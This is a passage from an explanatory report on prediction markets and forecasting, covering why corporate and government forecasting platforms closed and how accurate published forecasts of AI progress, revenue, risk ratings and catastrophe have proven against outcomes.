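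The Hewlett-Packard market that beat the official forecasts of printer sales apparently ended when the company's collaboration with academics at Caltech ended. The source is *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), a report that three members of the forecasting group Samotsvety wrote for the lending company Upstart. Robin Hanson says that the companies in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study also discontinued their markets, although Google later started again.

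Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a prediction market after it forecast problems with a project. One of these projects became a debacle that they believe most readers have heard of, but they cannot name it.

They suggest several reasons why managers might do this. Executives who expect a project to disappoint may not want anyone to measure its prospects in advance. They may already know about the problems and not want to discourage staff. Or they may worry about insider trading, because employees who learn that an important project is failing have inside information about the company's shares. Google avoided this problem by not running markets on the goals most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

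Four closures are hard to interpret without knowing how many other markets forecast trouble and stayed open. Cowgill and Zitzewitz list more than 30 organizations that had run markets. People are also more likely to remember and repeat a story about a suppressed warning than one about a market that nobody used.

### Forecasting platforms inside two governments

American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network, where thousands of participants bet points on world events. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared its forecasts with those in 41 well-regarded intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014. They turned 99 forecasts from the reports into questions and posted them on the market.

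The reports expressed likelihood in words, so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts to read them and write down the probability each report implied. For 83 of the questions, at least two analysts gave an answer, and on 22 of these their answers differed by 50 percentage points or more. A policymaker reading the same reports would presumably have been just as unsure what they meant.

The market's probabilities missed the outcome by 30 percentage points on average, and those inferred from the reports missed by 42. Both were poorly calibrated. Only 4 of the 15 events to which the market gave a probability of around 70% happened, and only 8 of 24 for the reports. The market had more recent news, but this doesn't seem to explain its lead. The lead was smaller on questions posted long after the report came out, and when the readers took recent events into account, the reports' average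 error fell only to 39 points.

A later reanalysis of the data raised a more serious objection. The probabilities that readers inferred from the reports were strongly correlated with the readers' own beliefs, and the forecasts readers made before opening the reports had Brier scores not significantly worse than the market's. The study may therefore show mainly that forecasts lose accuracy when one analyst puts them into words and another turns the words back into numbers. If so, the agencies could have gotten much of the market's benefit by asking their analysts for probabilities. Market participants also chose which questions to answer and when, but analysts writing reports usually can't.

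Other research doesn't settle the matter. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of studies that compared skilled generalists or prediction markets with experts, found surprisingly few studies and considerable weaknesses in their analysis.

The American market seems to have ended by April 2021, when the intelligence agencies had no active forecasting tournaments, though some continued in the Pentagon and elsewhere. Its forecasts had never become a regular part of intelligence reports. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals to find out why for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022). They called the agencies' behavior surprising given how often such platforms are more accurate than traditional analysis, though the reanalysis makes it a little less surprising.

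Britain opened its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used it to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and the fall in covid rates, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023). INFER, an American forecasting program, had just agreed to ask the same questions as Cosmic Bazaar on subjects including AI.

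The joint questions were due to close on INFER on January 1, 2024. That August, the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a company to supply and manage a crowd forecasting platform, so it was still interested in the idea. The government has since closed its internal platform, but the exact date and the reason are unclear. Without a comparison like Stastny and Lehner's, the closure is weak evidence that the government gave up a better forecast.

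### Fear of a record, or too little benefit

Hanson thinks managers avoid accurate forecasts because they don't want to be held accountable. According to *Heads In The Sand*, they like to claim after a failure that it was unforeseeable, but they can't if a market gave the project a 20% chance of success six months earlier and the whole company saw the price. Hanson also believes that people on a hiring committee often want a candidate who will strengthen their own faction. A market estimating how much each candidate would benefit the company would make that motive harder to hide.

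Yagudin and colleagues put more weight on cost and usefulness. A good question for a company market must concern something that employees know about and managers are unsure of, and it must resolve clearly. Few questions meet all these conditions. To resolve clearly, even "Who will control the US Senate?" needs rules for a 50–50 split and for independent senators. Questions about outside events attract traders but are less useful to the firm, which can often look up a market price instead. Knowing that a project will be late also doesn't help managers who are already doing all they can to speed it up.

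The bicycle firm from the previous section shows how much a better forecast might be worth. Its sales forecast is typically off by 1,000 bicycles, and it loses $100 on each unsold bicycle and $300 on each missed sale. Even with the best production plan, these errors cost it an average of about $127,000 a year. A market that made the typical error 14% smaller, as at Ford, would save about $18,000, and one that made it 4% smaller, as in some of Koch's markets, about $5,000. Yagudin and colleagues point out that if 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, their time costs between $1,000 and $40,000. The market could therefore cost more or less than it saves, and managers might not be able to tell which, since a saving of this size is easy to miss among the ordinary ups and downs of a business.

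Companies buy software that makes forecasts. Yagudin and colleagues mention programs that predict sales, staff departures and project completion dates, and one sales-forecasting company, People.ai, reached a valuation of $1.1 billion. Once such a program is running, each further forecast costs very little. These purchases suggest that companies don't dislike accurate forecasts in general, but a prediction of next month's sales rarely embarrasses anyone powerful. Scheduling software is a better test because it can predict that a manager will miss a deadline, and companies buy that too. However, the manager can presumably keep that prediction within the team, whereas every employee could see the predictions in Google's market.

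The four abrupt closures support Hanson's explanation, since a useless market would be no more likely to close just after bad news than at any other time. The quiet endings at Google and Hewlett-Packard fit the other explanation better. Nobody there seems to have objected to the forecasts, but nobody needed them enough to take over the markets when the enthusiasts left. Koch's markets fit both explanations, because they lasted almost five years and dealt with outside events that mattered to the company's business but for which none of its managers was to blame. The most plausible reading is that most markets closed through neglect, and that fear of a record closed some of those that threatened an important project.

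A company could distinguish between the two motives by offering project managers a market whose prices only they could see. Managers who fear a public record should accept it, while those who find the forecasts useless should still turn it down.

Both sides have promoted their own work. Hanson designed prediction markets and tried to interest firms in them, and Yagudin and colleagues recommend their own consultancy among the alternatives. Yagudin and colleagues also say they are much surer that the markets fail to catch on than of any explanation, and they accept that political disruption is probably part of the reason.

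### What happens to a probability in government

The executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former policy adviser at the UK Treasury, gives a third account. In this account, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, and they want help finding the right questions more than they want precise answers to other people's questions, but forecasters spend weeks debating the definition of a word in a question that no official asked.

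It is also hard to get probabilities to ministers. Senior officials and the minister's private office see a document first, and the director says they will probably send it back as too technical if it contains a bare percentage. Some ministers could not read a graph properly. In the director's experience, numbers are most useful earlier in the process, when two people in the same meeting discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart and have to explain why. It hardly matters for that purpose whether a forecaster is 2% more accurate than a rival.

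The director runs workshops of the kind this account recommends, so may be biased toward them, but has also seen the process firsthand. The account explains how a government could pay for forecasts and then not use them, even if nobody feared being held responsible. It may also be a reason to interpret the closures cautiously, since officials who never saw the probabilities cannot have rejected them for being accurate.

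### Public markets

Public prediction markets avoid some of the obstacles that company markets face. Anyone can read the prices for free, and no manager can close a market to hide bad news. If organizations badly wanted accurate forecasts but office politics stood in the way, we would expect them to use these markets heavily.

Schwarz examined this in an essay in Asterisk magazine (2026). He has worked for Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he too has a stake in the subject. The two largest public markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, handle billions of dollars in trades each month. About 90% of the money on Kalshi goes on sports, and more than 80% on Polymarket goes on sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections. Schwarz reviewed about 194,000 markets from between January 2024 and March 2026 and identified 6,797, or 3.5%, that might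 be useful to someone other than the bettors. That count depends on his own judgment of what is useful, and he used AI tools for much of the sorting.

Markets on AI are especially thin, with only dozens of them and $25 million in total trading. By comparison, traders put $238 million into the single question of whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to chair the Federal Reserve. Kalshi runs weekly markets on which AI model is best and settles them using rankings from Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes rather than by how well they do set tasks. Schwarz can't imagine a company choosing a supplier, or a policymaker choosing a regulation, based on such markets.

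More trading does not reliably make a market's forecasts more accurate. Schwarz found that markets with more trading were more accurate among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but he found no significant relationship among shorter markets. He suggests that the busiest ones may attract less knowledgeable traders, or that a few people making very large bets account for much of the volume.

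Organizations use public markets when a decision depends on them. Schwarz thinks energy traders and shipping companies benefited from the markets on the 2026 war with Iran, and news organizations increasingly quote the prices. But when Kalshi opened weekly markets on covid cases and vaccinations in 2021, no hospital system or health agency seems to have used them. They had good reason not to, since the average market drew only $8,000 in trades and several forecasts were badly wrong. Metaculus is a clearer case of neglect. By Schwarz's account, it has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, with minimal effect on institutions. Fear of an embarrassing record can't easily explain this, because Metaculus's forecasts would not have embarrassed most of the institutions that ignore it. But a public site can't provide forecasts of whether a particular company's project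 will finish on time, which is the kind Hanson thinks managers fear.

### The dispute over funding

In 2026 a forecaster who had once ranked first on the play-money prediction market Manifold urged effective altruists, who try to donate where it will do the most good, to stop funding forecasting. The forecaster estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it and could not point to clearly better decisions as a result, whereas donors to malaria prevention could point to about 200,000 lives saved. The forecaster argued that if forecasts were so useful, most of the money would go toward answering important questions, but much of it had gone to platforms and tools. The forecaster thought people kept funding forecasting because it is an enjoyable game that feels like useful work.

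The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which had received tens of millions of dollars, replied that much of the institute's influence, including through its work for AI companies, was confidential. One public example was a tournament whose participants predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing tests. According to the chief executive, this helped persuade the large funder Coefficient Giving to pay for better tests. The chief executive also argued that donors should compare forecasting with think tanks, whose influence is equally hard to measure, and that officials mostly want conditional forecasts, which prediction markets are bad at providing, but conceded that the results so far were "far from the dream".

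The original critic answered that people tend to overrate work their jobs depend on. Another reader noted that the reply relied mostly on examples about AI, so donors should judge the institute against other work on AI safety. A researcher who runs a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies expected most organizations that show an interest in forecasts to do nothing substantial with them, but some of these organizations control enormous budgets. If forecasts influenced 1% of a $100 billion annual budget and made that part 1% more effective, the gain would be $10 million a year, though nobody in the dispute had measured either percentage.

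The Swift Centre's director also thought donors had spent too much on platforms and research reports, but wanted them to pay for more work inside government rather than give up. The team that trains 50,000 British policy officials once wanted forecasting workshops, but the director could not find the money for them.

Donors who can't inspect confidential successes have little reason to count them in full, even if they are real. The institute's chief executive expects AI to make high-quality forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, so the cost of forecasting may soon matter less. If forecasts cost almost nothing and companies still shut down those about their own projects, Hanson's explanation will be much harder to dismiss.

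## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

The only way to judge the accuracy of forecasts about AI is to compare them with what happened. This is easiest for forecasts of what AI can do, because developers often publish new scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Fewer forecasts about the use of AI and the harm it causes have known outcomes, and nobody can yet score forecasts of a global catastrophe by 2050 or 2100.

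### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI results that came true:

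| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each result as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' figures would have an average Brier score of about 0.82, and the experts' figures about 0.58. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would have scored 0.25. But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so the forecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

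Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, so they were less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

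Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. It would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose even more than the forecasters expected.

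The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose estimates of long-run risk to believe, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Some of the risk estimates may still be better than others. With only 38 questions, many of them related, the tournament could easily have missed a real link. But its results don't show that either the optimists or the pessimists about AI risk are the better forecasters.

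### Forecasts for 2025

A later survey tested forecasts over a much shorter period. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict AI progress during 2025, and 421 people did. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. About three-quarters of the forecasters had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. As a group they believed in fast progress, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

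| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

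The forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, 7 points too high on one, and 13 and 20 points too low on the other two. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but a correction later raised that score to 72.6%.

The two best forecasts are slightly less impressive than they look in the table. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, so forecasting was easier for people who answered later. The RE-Bench result comes from a model that attempted only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks stronger models might have scored higher.

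The reasons people gave help explain the errors. Some people whose Cybench forecasts were too low had not extended the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, so they were partly forecasting what companies would disclose. On SWE-bench Verified, the models Epoch AI had tested had solved 87% of the problems between them, so the median forecast of 88% required a single model to solve slightly more than all of them combined. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, but its later page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that many of the tests OpenAI audited reject correct solutions.

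People who expected human-level machines after 2030 made slightly more accurate short-run forecasts than people who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. As in the 2022 tournament, these results did not settle the disagreement about the longer run.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reviewed these forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and made new ones for the end of 2026. One can already be scored. Cotra's median forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, was 169. The record was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the forecast almost exactly continued the trend. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, so the record rose by 20 points in under a year.

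Cotra also listed five tasks that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be wrong about one of them. The list included writing, from scratch, a mathematics or computer science paper good enough for a top journal or conference. AI has now produced results well above that standard, including some on the most famous problems in mathematics.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The story included numerical predictions, which the project later graded. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the quantities it tracked advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace.

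That figure depends on how the group averaged its results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average within each subject first, so that computing power would not dominate, and this gave a lower grade. The group deserves credit for choosing the harsher method, since people who grade their own forecasts have a reason to be generous.

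The group's largest error was on SWE-bench Verified, where it expected the record score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the record reached 74.5%. The group also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now estimates the lead at zero to two months.

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. At a success rate of 80%, this "time horizon" grew almost exactly as fast as the group's forecasting model had predicted. But the graph that the group originally published contained an error and showed faster growth. Actual growth was 66% as fast as that graph showed.

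The writers have since moved their dates back. They calculate that if progress continues at the 2025 pace, with some allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, the rapid advance they had placed in 2027 would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Other published scorecards are harder to interpret. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. It gives no probabilities or baseline, so we can't tell whether a hit rate of 48% is good. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted that by 2027 we would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. The scorecard rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. Four more are still open or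 too early to grade.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most surveys have different respondents each time, so a change in the average answer may only reflect a change in who responded. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It has asked the same people new questions about AI roughly every month since June 2025, and the panel will run for three years. At its launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

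The panel's groups of experts gave much the same forecasts, even though economists have a reputation for doubting AI progress and industry staff for exaggerating it. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference, not much more than chance would produce. Superforecasters usually agreed with the experts, and when they did not, they mostly expected less progress.

Few of the panel's forecasts have resolved, but early results suggest they were too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. Before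 GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest, but it still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year, meaning the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median and close to the other two.

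Forecasters have raised their expectations of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 when asked in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The scale runs up to 10. A 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and an 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their rating by less than one point.

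The panel forecast when AGI would arrive, defined as the point when most panelists would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. The median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assume that it does happen by then. A person who held all the experts' median views, including the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, would reach an overall probability of 50% only in about 2057.

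Both dates are much later than several AI company leaders have predicted, but earlier than experts used to predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047 in 2023. The researchers may have revised their forecasts because of AI's progress. But forecasters have also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, and 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, as 2050 was in 2026. Definitions differ between surveys, so the match may be a coincidence.

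### The Riemann hypothesis and the rules of the question

In 2025 LEAP asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution to each of these seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20% for 2030. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

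On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community verified it the next day. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI had announced in September a solution to another of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

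The question has not resolved, and for 2027 the answer will almost certainly be "no", even though the Riemann proof makes the panel look far too pessimistic. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in an approved outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if the Riemann proof had met the publication rule on the day of its release, the institute could not have considered it before November 2028. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute also wants mathematicians to understand the proof, and does not regard a computer's verification as enough. LEAP also requires that five specialists would agree that AI's part was original, important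 and unlikely without AI.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains how much these rules mattered. He noticed the two-year wait and gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the 2027 question resolves "no", his 2% will earn an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who correctly foresaw an AI proof in 2026 but overlooked the wait and said 60% would score 0.36.

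The panel's 20% for 2030 is also ambiguous, because forecasters with very different expectations of AI could have given it. To count, a solution has to appear by the end of 2028 and be recognized by 2030. The only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, waited about seven years for recognition. A forecaster who thought an eligible solution had a 40% chance of appearing and, if it did, a 50% chance of being recognized in time would answer 20%. So would a forecaster who ignored these rules and thought an AI solution had only a 20% chance of appearing.

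Other forecasters also thought such a result would probably come later, though their questions had different criteria. Before the proofs, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and the question requires an AI working independently and a peer-reviewed publication. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, Metaculus user isinlor (2020) asked only whether AI or people would solve the next one, and 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. This forecast was much less pessimistic because it did not depend on how soon a solution would come.

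### Revenue, risk levels and programmers' speed

Forecasters in the 2025 survey did worse at predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory than at predicting benchmark results. They expected the combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the true figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

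The AI Futures Project came closer when it forecast a single company's revenue. It predicted $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. It also predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion in 2026. OpenAI was at about $50 billion by the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), so that prediction was at least not much too high.

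People who follow AI closely can also overestimate its effect on everyone else. The median forecaster in the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but about 0.6% did.

The survey's questions about danger were about whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk ratings under its safety framework, which at the time used the levels low, medium, high and critical. The median forecast was a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the ability to act without human control, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score of these forecasts is about 0.26, no better than forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion,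 so that question had no answer. A company's rating is also only an indirect measure of danger, and none of these questions was about whether anyone would come to harm.

Forecasters have also overestimated how much AI would help programmers. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025 than when they worked without AI. The AI Futures Project (2026) acknowledged in a comment that *AI 2027*, published before the trial, had assumed too large a speed-up for early 2025. It thought the real speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what *AI 2027* had assumed for the start of the year.

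Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding depend partly on who measures it and how. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, and the median answer was that AI made them twice as productive at coding. They were a different group from the people in METR's trial, used later tools, and reported their own impressions, whereas METR timed the work. The AI Futures Project notes that doubling the speed of coding would speed up AI research by much less, because researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments. METR's trial is weak evidence about the far stronger tools of late 2026, but it is a good reason to measure such effects before building a forecast on them.

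### The order that did not count

In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on June 10, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

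The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains. But it had a larger effect than many restrictions that would have counted. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until July 1, and OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The institute said it would check whether events around GPT-5.6 met the rule. OpenAI's limit may not meet it if it was a voluntary response to a request.

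The rule has a purpose. Some panelists had expected a late date because governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it, and the order fits that reasoning well. But a company that read the 50% as the chance of a government taking its best model off the market would have been badly misled. Two questions, one about blocking a release and another about any order that makes a leading model unavailable, would have covered both concerns.

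### Catastrophe forecasts

The same survey asked about much worse outcomes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's figure was 35%. The institute also asked about a global catastrophe caused by AI, which it defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It asked for conditional forecasts, one for slow AI progress up to 2030 and one for rapid progress. The median expert gave these probabilities:

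| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and lead governments to act before so many people died.

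Nobody knows how accurate these numbers are, and waiting will help very little. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 2%, and we initially trust them equally. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, the chance that the first is the better forecaster falls only from 50% to about 48%. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it would come too late to be useful. This makes it hard to reward people for accurate answers to such questions.

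Conditional forecasts are harder still to score, because only one condition can come true. The panel also forecast losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. The FBI will publish its figure for 2026 long before anyone knows which forecast applied, and neither will apply if progress is between slow and rapid.

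### Which forecasters have earned trust

People who follow AI closely deserve some trust when they forecast benchmark scores about a year ahead, especially as a group. But they have not clearly outperformed a simple trend, so a buyer should ask any forecaster who departs from the trend to explain why. Experts in the 2022 tournament were less wrong about AI than superforecasters, but this is only a weak reason to prefer experts on capabilities, because the later panel's experts also forecast too low on programming. The superforecasters' success with world events has not carried over to AI so far, though they seem to be adjusting. By May 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, two years sooner than the experts expected.

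Benchmark forecasts from broad panels have more often been too low than too high, so a planner who uses them should prepare for faster progress than the median forecast. A planner who uses a detailed story of rapid change, such as *AI 2027*, should prepare for slower progress than it describes. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures for 2025, though not on revenue. No group has yet shown that it can forecast AI's effects on work, public opinion or safety with much accuracy. A forecaster's record on benchmarks is almost no guide to how accurate their forecasts of catastrophe are, so readers have to judge the arguments for themselves.

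## Forecasts made and bought by AI companies

Frontier AI companies know more about upcoming AI systems than outside forecasters do, and they have more money at stake. Their leaders predict progress in interviews and essays, and some companies pay outsiders for forecasts. Their safety frameworks depend on estimates of when models will become dangerous. A leader talking to investors may have reasons to exaggerate that don't apply to a safety team planning its own work.

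### How much code AI writes

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it, according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He didn't say whose code he meant. The forecast has the best chance of being right if he meant Anthropic's own, and the AI safety group Redwood Research graded it on that basis seven months later, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

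Later figures come from Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* and *When AI builds itself*, and from Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as quoted in Fortune (2026). The figures differ partly because they count different things. "Merged" code is code that engineers have added to the company's shared codebase.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Share | What it covers |
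|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | About 50% | Merged code at Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70% to 90% | Code written with Claude Code's assistance |
| January 2026 | Cherny | "Pretty much 100%" | Code across Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Merged code written by Claude |

The forecast did not come true on time, even at the company where it was most likely to. Redwood Research took "three to six months" to mean about a 65% chance within six months, which would earn a Brier score of 0.42. A skeptic who said 10% would have earned a better score of 0.01. But people who thought the idea absurd were also wrong. The blog Daring Fireball saved the prediction for a year, expecting it to look ridiculous, but its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei was not far off,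 though not exactly right.

Redwood Research was more troubled by how Amodei assessed his own prediction. In an autumn 2025 interview, he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked again, he said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists repeated the first answer. Redwood Research concluded that people should not rely on his offhand remarks, but it still trusted precise claims in Anthropic's official documents, which more people check for mistakes.

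The share of code is also a poor measure of progress, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI let them produce four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

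### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

In the same talk, Amodei predicted that in two, three or maybe four years (between 2027 and 2029), AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that a person can do remotely. He calls such AI "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and said he was 70% or 80% confident in the prediction. In the same month, however, Anthropic told the White House that it expected such "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027.

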